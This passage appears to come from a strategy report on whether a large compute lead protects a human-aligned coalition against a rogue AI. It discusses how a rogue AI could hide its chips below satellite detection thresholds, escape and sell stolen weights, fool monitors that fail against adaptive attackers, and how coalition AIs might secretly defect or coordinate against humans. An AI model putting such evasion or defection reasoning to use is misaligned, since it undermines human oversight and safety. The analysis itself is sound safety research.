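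Moonshot's rival Z.AI has faced both obstacles. It had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion weights, in November. One source blamed the delay partly on OpenAI's and Anthropic's increasingly effective safeguards against distillation, and said the chip rule could push the release into 2027. Meanwhile, Z.AI released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion weights and, the company says, performs like a model three or four times the size. Better methods seem to have made up for part of the shortage, but Z.AI still wants to train the larger model.

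These accounts of expected delays are anonymous, and companies that want the rules relaxed have a reason to complain. But Moonshot's pause in subscriptions was public, and it happened before the new rule.

### Anthropic's disclosure and unmonitored clusters

The leading models may have used less training compute than outsiders thought. On 4 December 2026 Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it had released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and some took far less. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said much of the recent improvement had come from better algorithms. He expects progress to speed up further as AI does more of the research on algorithms, even if training runs stay about the same size.

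McCandlish concluded that a regulatory threshold of 10^26 operations would miss some highly capable models. Anthropic accepted 10^26 as a starting point when it backed SB 53, California's AI safety law, but since June it has recommended 10^25. Anthropic believes it trains models more efficiently than its competitors, so the lower threshold might bring in more of its models than of theirs.

A training run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 70 million H100-hours, which would cost $210 million at an assumed price of $3 an hour. That is about 2% of what Anthropic spent on compute in the third quarter of 2026, according to You. A rival with a hundredth of Anthropic's compute budget could pay for half of the run every quarter. If it spent its whole budget on training, its disadvantage would shrink from 100 to 1 in spending to 2 to 1 in training compute.

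But the rival's model could be much worse, because much of Anthropic's remaining compute goes into the experiments that make 10^26 operations enough. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

The disclosure started an argument on LessWrong about whether governments can control AI by monitoring large groups of chips. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) called it really bad news for most proposed international agreements of this kind. One of them, called Plan A, would make new algorithms public, on the assumption that inspectors would be watching every cluster large enough to use them dangerously. If frontier models need less compute than the plan's designers thought, smaller clusters that nobody watches may soon be able to use the algorithms dangerously, or may already be able to. Another commenter, 2001zhaozhao, added that secret projects would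 be easier than the plan assumes, so a pause in development couldn't last as long.

Vladimir Nesov replied that Anthropic's statement covers most of its models but not necessarily the strongest. Claude Mythos and Claude Fable may well have used more than 10^26 FLOP, and so may Opus 5.5. Suppose that Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP to train, and that methods discovered since then have cut the compute needed to a third. Training an equally good model would still take 10^26 FLOP, and matching Fable 5.2 would take more.

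Nesov's figures are guesses. He first estimated the Opus 4 models at about 3 × 10^26 FLOP, but now thinks Anthropic used perhaps half as much hardware for them as he had assumed. Anthropic also didn't specify the numerical precision of the operations it counted, which makes comparisons with outside estimates less exact.

Even if Nesov is right, the monitors have only a limited amount of time. A run of 10^26 FLOP would occupy about 32,000 H100s for three months, which would be hard to hide. If methods improve sixfold a year and everyone has access to them, the same model would take 10^25 FLOP about 15 months later, and 3,200 H100s could train it in three months. Everyone would have that access under Plan A, which requires developers to publish. Keeping the methods secret would slow this down but also make it harder for outsiders to check what developers are doing.

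### What could a rogue AI in hiding use?

A rogue AI could download an open-weight model on its first day. If it started from the best one, the coalition would lead it by around 8 points, based on the gap Epoch AI measured in early 2026. A hundredfold difference in training compute would otherwise give the coalition a lead of 18 points. The lead would be larger than 8 points if the coalition used unreleased models. Governments could stop further releases, but they couldn't recall copies that people had already downloaded.

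Running such a model takes far fewer chips than training it. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, which at one byte each would fill the memory of about 35 H100s. A rogue AI hiding with only 1,600 H100s might still run about 45 copies.

A rogue AI could use published research, but it couldn't hire people. It could distil an open-weight model on its own servers without anyone noticing, but to learn from the coalition's best closed models, it would need accounts with their developers. The delay at Z.AI suggests that developers can make this difficult even for a large company, and in a conflict they could refuse all unknown customers. Training on popular benchmarks would raise the AI's scores without helping it much in a conflict.

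For some attacks, an open-weight model may already be good enough. Epoch AI gave Firefox security patches that had not yet reached users to GLM 5.3, the best open-weight model on Epoch's index of hacking ability. Bogaart and colleagues report that the model worked backwards from the patches to the flaws and built working exploits for six versions of the browser, for about $1,000 each. At the time, it was six to seven months behind the best closed models. A larger lead in training compute would not take this ability away from anyone who already has the weights, but getting patches to users sooner would block this kind of attack.

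## How large a handicap can extra compute offset?

A coalition has to obey the law, train its models to refuse some requests, monitor what they do and test them before release. A rogue AI can skip all of this. A handicap is any loss of effectiveness that only the coalition accepts. Extra compute improves a model slowly, so the coalition needs a great deal of it to make up for even a modest loss of ability.

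### Converting lost ability into compute

If an index rises by b points for every tenfold increase in training compute, making up for a loss of h points takes

10^(h/b)

times the compute. A loss of 2b points therefore cancels a hundredfold advantage. On Epoch AI's index, that is about 18 points, using the slope that Ho and colleagues measured.

The next table applies the same reasoning to other measures, using Hoffmann's exponent of 0.155 for errors and the estimate by Whitfill and colleagues for time horizons.

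| Handicap | Compute needed to make up for it |
|---|---|
| 1 index point | 1.3 times |
| 9 index points | 10 times |
| 18 index points | 100 times |
| 10% more errors | 1.8 times |
| Twice as many errors | 88 times |
| Time horizon cut by half | 4.7 times |

Estimates of how much compute would offset a given handicap are good to an order of magnitude at best. A safeguard that doubled a model's errors would cancel nearly all of a hundredfold compute lead. But doubling the errors per step should also halve the time horizon, and by the table's estimate, only 4.7 times the compute would make up for that. The two figures differ because measured time horizons grow much faster with compute than the formula for errors predicts. The index slope is also uncertain. A hundredfold lead could be worth anywhere from 13 to 30 points, so making up for a 9-point loss could take between 4 and 24 times the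 compute.

### Converting delay into compute

If effective compute grows by a factor of g each year, a coalition that always waits d years before using a new model gives up a factor of g^d in effective compute. If better methods make effective compute grow sixfold a year, the coalition loses a factor of 1.16 by waiting 30 days and a factor of 6 by waiting a year. A wait of about 2.6 years would use up a hundredfold lead.

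The sixfold rate may be too high for methods alone, since the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of two- to sixfold. If the coalition's training runs are also growing, the rate is too low, and the coalition's effective compute might grow 24-fold a year.

| Wait before use | Cost at 2-fold a year | Cost at 6-fold | Cost at 24-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 1.06 | 1.16 | 1.30 |
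| 3 months | 1.2 | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| 1 year | 2 | 6 | 24 |
| Wait that uses up a hundredfold lead | 6.6 years | 2.6 years | 1.4 years |

Short delays reduce effective compute only modestly at any of these rates. An American executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release (Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, 2026). With a 30-day delay, the coalition would lose at most about a quarter of its effective compute.

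A delay before public release is also a smaller handicap than the formula gives if the coalition's defenders can use the model in the meantime. The public waited about two months longer than Anthropic's selected defenders for a model of Claude Mythos Preview's class. At the sixfold rate, that extra wait set the public back by a factor of about 1.35 but did not set back those defenders.

### The same handicap in two contests

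Some handicaps directly reduce the coalition's chance of winning, such as a rule against using its best tactic. Suppose such a rule divides the coalition's odds by ten. A hundredfold compute lead can offset this if the contest exponent k, the power to which the compute ratio is raised to give the odds of winning, is large enough.

| Contest exponent | Odds at 100 to 1 | Odds with the handicap | Chance of winning with it | Extra compute to restore the old odds |
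|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 316 to 1 | 32 to 1 | 97% | 6.3 times |
| 0.6 | 16 to 1 | 1.6 to 1 | 61% | 46 times |
| 0.25 | 3.2 to 1 | 0.32 to 1 | 24% | 10,000 times |

At the exponent Jones measured for Hex, the rule barely changes the coalition's odds. At an exponent of 0.25, the coalition would probably lose, and it would need 10,000 times as much compute to restore its old odds, because offsetting a tenfold loss in odds takes 10^(1/k) times as much compute, where k is the exponent. No board game has shown an exponent as low as 0.25, but a rough estimate from the WeirdML benchmark was about 0.3.

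A year's delay at the sixfold rate, by contrast, cuts the compute ratio from 100 to about 17, which still favours the coalition at any positive exponent. With an exponent of 0.25, the odds fall only from 3.2 to 2.0. So where compute matters little, the coalition would keep its advantage after a year's delay but could lose it by giving up a good tactic.

Fogelson and colleagues mention an extreme case, a contract that goes to whichever model scores highest. The leading model still wins the contract if its handicap is smaller than its lead, but loses it if the handicap is even slightly larger.

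### What safety training costs

The safety tax, or alignment tax, is the ability a model loses in safety training. *Safety Tax* (2025) measured it in models already trained to reason in writing before answering. That training had made the models less safe. Safety training restored their safety but lowered their scores on three reasoning benchmarks, and the training set that made them safest also reduced their accuracy the most. *Safety Tax* concluded that the trade-off seemed unavoidable when safety training comes after reasoning training.

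Later work is more optimistic. *SAVeR²* (2026) defines the tax as the drop in reasoning performance from the original model, and tries to avoid any drop by training on moderately difficult examples with rewards that a program can check. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) instead adds synthetic text to the ordinary training data, and reports only a marginal effect on general ability. A survey, *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), finds that the evidence so far supports measuring safety and usefulness together rather than assuming that improving one must reduce the other.

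Suppose safety training lowers a model's benchmark score from 50% to 45%. By the index's formula, the model loses 1 index point if the benchmark is as steep as ARC-AGI and 2.5 if it is as shallow as WeirdML. Making up for this would take 1.3 to 1.9 times the training compute, which a coalition with a hundredfold compute lead could easily spare.

### What monitoring costs

Monitoring uses compute that could otherwise run models, so it reduces the number of copies the coalition can put to work but doesn't make each copy less capable. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) note in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that having a second, equally capable model check every exchange could double the cost. If it did, a coalition that could run 100 copies for each one the rogue AI runs could put only 50 of them to work.

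Other methods use much less compute. A probe is a small program that reads the numbers a model computes internally as it processes a request, and looks for patterns typical of harmful requests. The model computes those numbers anyway, so the probe adds very little work. In tests on requests for help with hacking, Google DeepMind's best probes did about as well as a language model with less than a ten-thousandth of the compute. Consulting the language model only when the probe was unsure gave better results, and took about a fiftieth of the compute of using the language model every time.

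Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the company's first system for blocking dangerous requests increased compute use by 23.7% and led Claude to refuse an extra 0.38% of harmless queries. The new system checks exchanges with a probe first and passes only suspicious ones to a larger classifier. It increases compute use by about 1% and refuses 0.05% of harmless queries. With that 1% overhead, the coalition could run 99 copies instead of 100.

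These systems look for users with bad intentions. Checking whether the coalition's own AI agents are secretly working against it may be harder. In *Six Thoughts On AI Safety*, Barak thinks safety might require using more compute for monitoring than for the work itself. Even if the coalition used nine times as much for monitoring as for the work, it could still run ten copies for each of the rogue AI's. More seriously, monitoring can fail no matter how much compute it uses. Kramár and colleagues say their techniques don't significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the monitor.

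### Removing knowledge from a model

Rathi and Radford (2026) measured the effect of one safeguard, data filtering, in terms of compute. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, they trained models of up to 1.8 billion weights on text from which they had removed medical content. Small models know too little about dangerous subjects to give useful results, so they used medicine as a stand-in.

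The largest filtered model predicted medical text no better than an ordinary model trained with a 7,000th of the compute. It scored near chance on medical exams, with no noticeable loss in other subjects. Removing whole documents, rather than individual words and phrases, was equivalent to dividing the compute by only about 30.

If a coalition filtered hacking out of its training data with similar results, a hundredfold compute lead would become a 70-fold disadvantage in that subject. Recovering the ability would take more than 7,000 times the compute, because the filtered models also improved more slowly with scale. The coalition might still want such a model for public use, since anyone who stole it would get a model with the same gap. Its defenders would need a second, unfiltered model.

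### Claude Fable 5

Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026 with classifiers to detect requests involving hacking, biology, chemistry or attempts to distil the model. When a classifier flagged a request in Anthropic's own apps, Claude Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model, answered instead. Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

The handicap was tiny when averaged over all kinds of work. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, which collects independent tests, reports that Fable 5 scored 75.14% on a broad index from the testing company Vals AI when Opus 4.8 answered the questions Fable 5 refused, and 74.92% when Vals AI counted those questions as failures. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the same change in scoring lowered the result from 93.18% to 55.56%, so Opus 4.8 had correctly answered about 38% of all the questions. On an exam that both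 models find easy, refusing questions lowers the score much more than passing them to a weaker model does.

In hacking, the substitute is much weaker. The Decoder reports that Claude Mythos 5, which is Fable 5 without the hacking safeguards, scores 78% on ExploitBench, a test of exploiting software flaws, while Opus 4.8 scores 40%. Switching from Mythos 5 to Opus 4.8 therefore divides the odds of success by about five. That is a loss of 8 index points if ExploitBench is as steep as ARC-AGI and 21 if it is as shallow as WeirdML, equivalent to dividing training compute by between 8 and 200. In the worst case, a safeguard that hardly affects the average score could cancel the coalition's whole lead in hacking, where it most needs one.

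Anthropic avoided much of this drawback by giving Mythos 5 to a small group of defenders and infrastructure providers. The handicap then applies to everyone else, including ordinary companies trying to secure their own systems.

Biologists had a similar problem. Anthropic deliberately blocked almost all biology questions at launch, because waiting for more precise safeguards would have delayed the model by weeks or months. By August it had cut these blocks by about 85%, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), though questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model. At the sixfold rate, a three-month delay would have meant losing a factor of 1.6 in every subject. Anthropic instead accepted a much larger loss in biology alone.

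The effect of another safeguard was harder to estimate because users weren't told when it applied. At launch, Fable 5 gave deliberately weakened answers to some requests for help with developing advanced AI. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic (Fortune, 2026). It has since stated in a revised system card that these safeguards no longer differ in nature from the others. A defender who doesn't know that an answer has been weakened may trust it instead of switching to another model.

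### Handicaps that compute can't offset

A larger training run makes up for lost ability, and more chips make up for the compute used for monitoring, but neither changes the rules on what the coalition may do. If Anthropic had trained Fable 5 with a hundred times the compute and kept the same classifiers, flagged requests would still have gone to Opus 4.8.

A legal bar works the same way. Suppose the coalition can win one contest in ten only by doing something illegal, such as breaking into a server in a country that hasn't given permission. At the Hex exponent, a coalition with a hundredfold compute lead would win 99.7% of contests without the bar and 89.7% with it. Raising the ratio to 10,000 to 1 brings the win rate to 90%, and no amount of compute can raise it further. Better models might still help by finding a legal way to win some of the barred contests.

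A government can also use the law to remove a model entirely. On 12 June 2026, three days after the launch, the American government used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw both Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and they returned on 1 July. By the delay formula, 19 days is a handicap of only a factor of 1.10. But anyone who needed Mythos 5 to stop an attack during those days had to use a weaker model.

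Human approval adds a fixed amount of time. If a job takes one copy of a model W hours, n copies share it perfectly, and an official needs H hours to approve the result, the coalition finishes after

W/n + H

hours. A rogue AI with one copy and no official finishes after W. With 100 copies and a 24-hour approval, the coalition takes 25 hours over a job that takes the rogue AI 100. For a job that takes the rogue AI 10 hours, the coalition needs just over 24, and a million copies would save it only about six minutes. It loses the race on every job that the rogue AI can finish in less than about a day.

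Barak argues that human institutions adapt more slowly than AI systems act. The coalition could speed up approval by changing its procedures. If officials on call could decide within an hour, the coalition would lose only the races that take the rogue AI about an hour or less. Officials could also approve some responses in advance, such as disconnecting an infected server, so that the defending AI wouldn't have to wait.

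## Would a hundredfold compute advantage protect the coalition?

A hundredfold compute advantage would probably protect the coalition from a rogue AI that has to outgrow it to win. The advantage would help much less against one that runs a copy of a frontier model and needs only a single successful attack. In either case, the coalition would have to devote a good part of its compute to defence, and the AI systems running on that compute would have to be loyal.

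### Barak's case for optimism

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard, argues in *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* that humanity can survive a superintelligent AI with hostile aims. He starts with North Korea, which has an estimated 50 or more nuclear bombs and a leader he considers one of the most "misaligned" people who ever lived. A country with those weapons might have ruled the world two hundred years ago, but North Korea is now poor and isolated, and other countries are far stronger. Barak infers that the damage a hostile actor can do depends on its power relative to everyone else's.

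Barak measures AI intelligence in compute, so the side with more chips has more intelligence. Order holds today because the world spends more on defence, policing and safety than criminals, terrorists and rogue states spend on attacks. AI will make both kinds of spending more effective. Barak expects the same balance to hold as long as the defenders' AIs have far more compute than the attackers'.

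Barak allows for AI to help attackers and defenders unequally, as long as the difference is finite. Suppose a unit of compute does m times as much for an attacker as for a defender. The defenders then need more than m units for each of the attacker's, so a ratio of 100 to 1 is enough if m is 20 but not if it is 500. Barak doesn't estimate m. His argument is a reason to believe that some ratio is safe, but that ratio could be well above 100.

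Barak's later essay *Machines of Faithful Obedience* adds two conditions. AIs that obey responsible people must run on the vast majority of the world's inference compute, and people must work to make defence easier relative to attack. He expects obedient AIs to dominate for commercial and cultural reasons. The second condition depends more on choices, such as using AI to strengthen software security and vaccine development before anyone uses it for attacks. The first condition concerns the chips that run models, so it depends on the ratio between the two sides' working copies, which can be very different from the ratio of their training compute.

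Paul Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019) reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument, which he credits to Jessica Taylor. Suppose a hostile AI controls 1% of the world's resources and humans control the other 99%, divided into 99 groups that each have as much as the AI. If every group can gain influence as effectively as the AI, then by symmetry each should end up with as much influence as the AI, and humans keep 99% of the total.

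The argument works only if the humans can copy whatever the rogue AI does. Christiano calls this the strategy-stealing assumption. It holds that for any strategy an AI could use to influence the long-run future, a group of humans with similar resources has an equivalent one. If the rogue AI makes money by trading shares, for example, an obedient AI can trade the same way and put the money in its owners' account. A majority can copy a minority like this, though the reverse isn't always possible.

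On this assumption, a coalition that starts with 100 times the rogue AI's resources still has 100 times as much at the end, and the rogue AI survives with about 1% of the world's influence. Christiano notes that a large majority can also do better than copying, by stopping the minority from doing something bad. He thinks the assumption isn't strictly true but is close enough to act on, and he lists eleven ways it could fail. The most important is that humans may not know how to build AIs that do what they want, in which case they would have no AIs to copy the strategy with.

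### Threats and single disasters

Relative power may decide who governs, but it doesn't limit how much damage the weaker side can do. With fifty bombs, North Korea could kill millions of people no matter how many its enemies have, and they have to take that into account.

Christiano describes a bargaining version of this problem, in which a group with 1% of the power threatens to destroy the world unless it gets half of everything. The other 99% can't copy the strategy, because they want the world to survive. An AI that doesn't care about people could also threaten to release an engineered plague or ruin the ecosystems that humans depend on. If such a threat worked, a lead of 99 to 1 would turn into an even split. Christiano has no firm view on how serious this is, and he points out that an AI could be vulnerable too, since it depends on a lot of complicated infrastructure.

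Barak replies that very large attacks are disproportionately hard. Killing a thousand people in one terrorist attack is much harder than killing the same number in many small ones. He expects damage to follow an S-curve as the attacker's effort increases. Better technology may reduce the effort needed for any given amount of damage, but killing everyone would remain extremely difficult.

He also doubts that attackers are short of intelligence. In his view, Pearl Harbor and the attacks of 11 September 2001 and 7 October 2023 mostly set back the attackers' own aims, so attackers who were better at predicting the outcome might not have attacked. More intelligence would have been more useful to the defenders. This argument is less reassuring about a rogue AI than about people, because a rogue AI might not mind the kind of retaliation that made those attacks self-defeating.

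Barak argues that if obedient AIs have most of the compute, they will discover dangerous new technologies first, which leaves time to prepare. He therefore rejects the philosopher Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, which holds that civilisation will by default be devastated once technology reaches some level. Barak thinks the COVID-19 pandemic disproved Bostrom's assumption that governments have little capacity for prevention, because governments quickly imposed very harsh restrictions.

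A hundredfold lead makes it likely that the coalition discovers a given danger first, but it doesn't guarantee that a defence exists or that the coalition can deploy it in time. COVID-19, for example, killed millions of people despite the restrictions. The chance of being ready for every danger also falls as the number of dangers grows. If the coalition has a 95% chance of being ready for each of ten independent threats, it has only about a 60% chance of being ready for all of them.

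### The rogue employee

Compute is a poor measure of intelligence when one side can copy the other's work. A rogue AI that runs a copy of the coalition's frontier model starts with the same ability, however much more compute the coalition has.

The coalition can get a more capable model only by training one. If its effective compute grows 24-fold a year and the rogue AI never improves its copy, the coalition leads by about 3 points on Epoch AI's index after three months and 12 after a year. The gap reaches 18 points, the estimated value of a hundredfold compute advantage, after about 1.4 years. It takes more than three years if the rogue AI can use all of the coalition's new methods, because the coalition's lead then comes only from its larger training runs.

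*Rogue AGI Embodies Valuable Intellectual Property* (Xu and Shulman, 2021) considers a company called Alpha that spends a trillion dollars training an AI called Alice, which then copies itself onto the internet. Alpha starts with somewhere between a hundred and a million times as many resources as the escaped copy, so Alpha's safety costs would have to be enormous for the copy to overtake it just by avoiding such costs.

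Xu and Shulman compare Alice to an employee with $100 million who leaves a trillion-dollar hedge fund and competes with it. The employee has a 10,000th of the fund's money. Even if unethical methods gave the employee twice the fund's yearly growth rate, they write, it would take 13 years to catch up. In general, the time is

t = ln r / ln(gE / gF)

where r is the starting ratio, and gE and gF are the factors by which the employee's and the fund's money multiply each year. The figure of 13 years requires gE to be twice gF, so that the employee's money doubles every year while the fund's doesn't grow at all, for example.

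Hoagy, a commenter on the post, points out that a doubled growth rate could also mean 10% a year instead of 5%. On that reading, Hoagy puts the time at 189 years, but the exact formula gives 198. The next table shows the results of both readings for other starting ratios.

| Starting ratio | Employee's multiple is twice the fund's | Employee earns 10% a year, fund earns 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 to 1 | 13 years | 198 years |
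| 100 to 1 | 6.6 years | 99 years |
| 10 to 1 | 3.3 years | 49 years |

Hoagy adds that capital can move much faster than it grows. For instance, investors have entrusted trillions of dollars to BlackRock, far more than the company could have earned by reinvesting its profits. A rogue AI that persuaded people to lend it money or rent it chips could expand much faster than one that relied on its own income.

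Xu and Shulman mainly argue that the employee's bank balance understates what the employee takes from the fund. Much of a hedge fund's value is in its trading strategies, so an employee who knows them may take closer to 10% of the fund's value than 0.01%. Alice takes even more, because Alice's weights are Alpha's main product. A starting ratio of 10 to 1 shortens the 13 years to 3.3.

Alice could turn this into money by selling its weights to a competitor, Beta. Xu and Shulman assume that a monopoly on the technology is worth one to three times the training cost, that competition halves the profits, and that Beta wins 10% to 50% of the market. They value the weights at $50 billion to $1.5 trillion, though on those assumptions the upper figure should be $750 billion. Another commenter, Ben Pace, objects that a second seller can reduce profits by much more than half, because the companies can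 keep undercutting each other. Xu acknowledges that he isn't sure how this would work out.

The sale also requires a model that buyers can't get elsewhere. A rogue AI that started from an open-weight model would have nothing to sell, because anyone can download the same file. A stolen copy of the coalition's best model would be very valuable, at least until a better one came out. The coalition could make the purchase a crime, though Xu and Shulman note that Beta might be in a country where Alpha's government has no authority.

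Other commenters object to counting resources at all. Donald Hobson says that resources can be stolen or sabotaged, so a side may not keep the ones it has. Daniel Kokotajlo compares Alice to Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso de Albuquerque, who conquered much larger populations with small forces. He adds that Alpha still has its own copy of Alice, which may refuse to cooperate or quietly undermine Alpha's plans.

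A coalition in that position couldn't trust its best model. If it had to fall back on one six months older, then at the recent pace of progress it would start about 8 index points behind the rogue AI, which is equivalent to having about an eighth of the training compute. The coalition could use its extra chips to train a replacement, but it would first have to work out what had gone wrong.

### Are the coalition's AIs on its side?

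Holden Karnofsky's *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* extends this worry to all AIs, not only one that has escaped. Even AIs no smarter than people could win if there were enough of them. According to one older estimate, the computing power used to train the first human-level AI could run several hundred million copies of it for a year. Karnofsky doesn't think a balance of power between many companies and governments would help if the AIs on every side coordinated against humans. He would compare the numbers and resources of all AIs with those of all humans.

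Even a little disloyalty among the coalition's AIs would greatly reduce its advantage in the standard example. If the AIs running on 1 of the coalition's 100 units of compute changed sides, the ratio would fall from 100 to 1 to about 50 to 1 (99 against 2). If the AIs on a tenth of its compute changed sides, the ratio would be about 8 to 1. Buying more chips wouldn't help much, because a tenth of the new ones would presumably run disloyal AIs too, and the ratio would stay below 9 to 1 however many the coalition bought.

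Barak's first condition, that obedient AIs run on most of the inference compute, assumes that the coalition's own AIs are loyal. He believes that researchers will learn to train AIs that follow instructions faithfully and report honestly on what they do, though he expects the transition to be risky. A commenter on the essay thinks it plausible that very capable AIs will pass a developer's checks while secretly having other long-term aims. A compute lead strengthens whatever AIs the coalition runs, loyal or not, so the coalition has to know that they are loyal before it can rely on the lead.

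### When is attack cheaper than defence?

In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) asked what happens to a conflict when both sides invest more but the ratio of their investments stays the same. In their models of a ground invasion and of hacking, growing investment helps the attacker at first and the defender later.

In the invasion model, the defender has to guard a long border without knowing where the attack will come, while the attacker can concentrate its whole force at one point. An old military rule of thumb is that an attacker needs about three times the defender's strength at a point to break through. Suppose the defender has 100 times as many troops as the attacker and spreads them evenly over N points. Each point then has 100/N times the attacker's whole force, so the attacker can break through if N is greater than 300.

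A country has far more than 300 hospitals, power stations and waterworks, so a hundredfold lead wouldn't be enough if the coalition had to guard each of them separately. Software is easier to defend in this respect, because every organisation that uses a program can install the same fix, whereas a soldier can guard only one place at a time.

The hacking model counts flaws that the attacker has found and the defender hasn't. If a system has N flaws, and one unit of effort finds one flaw on average, the attacker can expect to have

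S = min(N, A) · (N − min(N, D)) / N

such flaws, where A is the attacker's effort and D is the defender's. The first factor is the number of flaws the attacker finds, and the rest of the formula is the share that the defender has missed. The table uses a system with 10,000 flaws. Its last column gives the result if the coalition made only as much effort as the rogue AI.

| Rogue AI's effort | Coalition's effort | Flaws only the rogue AI knows | The same with equal effort |
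|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 9 | 10 |
| 50 | 5,000 | 25 | 50 |
| 90 | 9,000 | 9 | 89 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 0 | 99 |

A hundredfold lead hardly matters in the first two rows, because the coalition has found so few of the flaws that nearly all of the rogue AI's discoveries are new. The rogue AI does best when the coalition has found half of the flaws. Its position gets worse as the coalition finds more, and once the coalition has found them all, the rogue AI has no new flaws left to find. The compute ratio is the same in every row, so to judge its safety the coalition also needs to know how much of the system it has searched.

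Garfinkel and Dafoe assume that no new code adds flaws during the search and that the two sides search independently. New flaws would help the attacker. Overlap between the searches would help the defender, who would already know about more of the flaws the attacker found. A rogue AI running a copy of the coalition's model might be especially likely to find the same flaws as the coalition. Garfinkel and Dafoe also treat a flaw as harmless once the defender has found it, but in Epoch AI's Firefox test, an open-weight model built working exploits from patches that hadn't yet reached users.

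Against some kinds of attack, defence never reaches the point where it wins. Garfinkel and Dafoe give the example of missiles fired at a ship. If each defensive missile has a 5% chance of hitting its target, and the ship fires 100 of them for every incoming missile, about 0.6% of the incoming missiles get through. On average, that is fewer than one if the attacker fires 100 missiles, but 59 if it fires 10,000. The ship can't surround itself with a solid wall of missiles, so the expected number of hits keeps growing as both sides build more.

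In cryptography, by contrast, defence takes so much less computation than attack that a 100 to 1 compute advantage for the attacker would make little difference. Barak notes that the work of breaking a code grows exponentially with the length of the key, while the work of using it grows far more slowly. He regards this as very lucky, and it is unknown whether AI systems can be made more reliable with as little extra work.

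The value of m, the attacker's advantage per unit of compute, therefore varies greatly between fields. *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World* rates biology as strongly favouring attack at present, though it calls its ratings speculative. It recommends several layers of defence, so that each catches some of what the others miss. Under what the essay calls the "single domain theorem", such a defence still fails if the attacker can win in one field and that field alone is enough for a takeover. The theorem is nearly true by definition, but whether any such field exists is a hard question.

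If the coalition must hold out in every field and is weak in one, it gains little from extra strength in the others. Suppose it has a 99% chance of holding out in each of four fields and a 70% chance in a fifth. Its chance of holding out in all five is 67%. Perfect defences in the first four would raise that only to 70%, while raising the fifth to 90% would bring the total to 86%. The coalition should put its extra compute where it is weakest, though in biology the weakness may be a shortage of laboratories or vaccine factories, which chips can't directly replace.

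### Divided or busy

Most of the world's chips do commercial work, so the coalition wouldn't have all of its compute available for defence. If the coalition used 5 of its 100 units for defence and the rogue AI used its single unit for attack, the coalition's effective advantage would be 5 to 1.

Christiano makes the same point about long-term influence. People care about many things besides who controls the distant future. If humans spend only a tenth of their resources on long-term influence and the AI spends everything, he wouldn't be surprised if the AI's share of influence rose from 1% to 10%. He doesn't expect this to ruin the argument, because most of what people want in the short term is compatible with defending themselves, and a majority could tax those who save everything for later.

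Barak proposes always devoting a fixed and sufficiently high fraction of compute to safety research, monitoring and protection. He prefers this to having developers use AI for safety first and commerce afterwards, because he doesn't expect a clear gap between AIs becoming expert researchers and companies deploying them everywhere. In an emergency, governments could also raise the ratio quickly by taking over commercial chips, but people would need to have noticed the emergency.

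Rivalry within the coalition wastes compute in another way. Suppose five companies use the same software, which has 10,000 flaws, and each company finds 2,000 of them. If they keep their discoveries to themselves, each company fixes only the 2,000 it found, and a rogue AI that has found 100 flaws could use about 80 of them against any one company. If the companies share what they find, they fix about 67% of the flaws, since they often find the same ones, and the rogue AI can use about 33. If they also divide the search between them, they can fix every flaw. In all three cases, the coalition puts in 100 times as much effort as the rogue AI.

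Christiano worries that AIs may cooperate more easily than people do, because they may be able to state their aims precisely and therefore bargain over them. But he thinks people have adequate ways to pool their efforts, such as dividing the proceeds fairly or giving each member a vote on how to use them. Wei Dai, commenting on the post, sees a more basic difficulty. An obedient AI respects its users' judgement even when they are mistaken, and users often fail to understand complicated strategies. The coalition might therefore be unable to copy a rogue AI's best moves even with equally good models.

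Extra compute only partly offsets the handicap of legal limits, which could also keep parts of the coalition from acting together. *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World* points out that a police AI could act only after someone had broken the law, and only on its own state's territory. But working within the law gives the coalition money, staff, public trust and the cooperation of the authorities, which a rogue AI has to steal, buy or do without.

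### Can a rogue AI hide and train at the same time?

According to *Contradictory tasks of rogue AI*, a rogue AI has to hide, improve itself and gather resources, and each of these gets in the way of the others. A large training run could reveal where it is, but if it doesn't train, it falls behind every other AI project. Gathering money, allies and chips takes time away from research and attracts attention.

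A commenter objected that small AI companies already do large training runs without revealing any details. The reply was that the companies that rent them data centres presumably know who they are. Unlike a start-up, a rogue AI would have to hide its identity as well as what it is training.

The more compute a rogue AI keeps in one place, the harder it is to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) report in *How to Catch a GPU* that satellites reliably detect facilities that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s. A rogue AI with one percent of the world's compute would exceed that threshold about 16-fold if it kept all its chips at one site. According to Epoch AI, the largest AI data centre, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, draws 1,246 megawatts, so a site drawing a hundredth as much power would still be slightly above the threshold.

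A site with 10,000 H100s, small enough to escape satellites, could still train a model. At a realistic speed, a run of 10^24 FLOP, the size of the rogue AI's model in the standard example, would take about three days. A run of 10^25 would take a month, and one of 10^26 nearly ten months. Hiding therefore doesn't stop the rogue AI from training, but it limits how large it can grow while the coalition keeps expanding. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* projected that within two years the largest training run could use about 2.5 million H100-equivalents, 250 times as many as the hidden site has.

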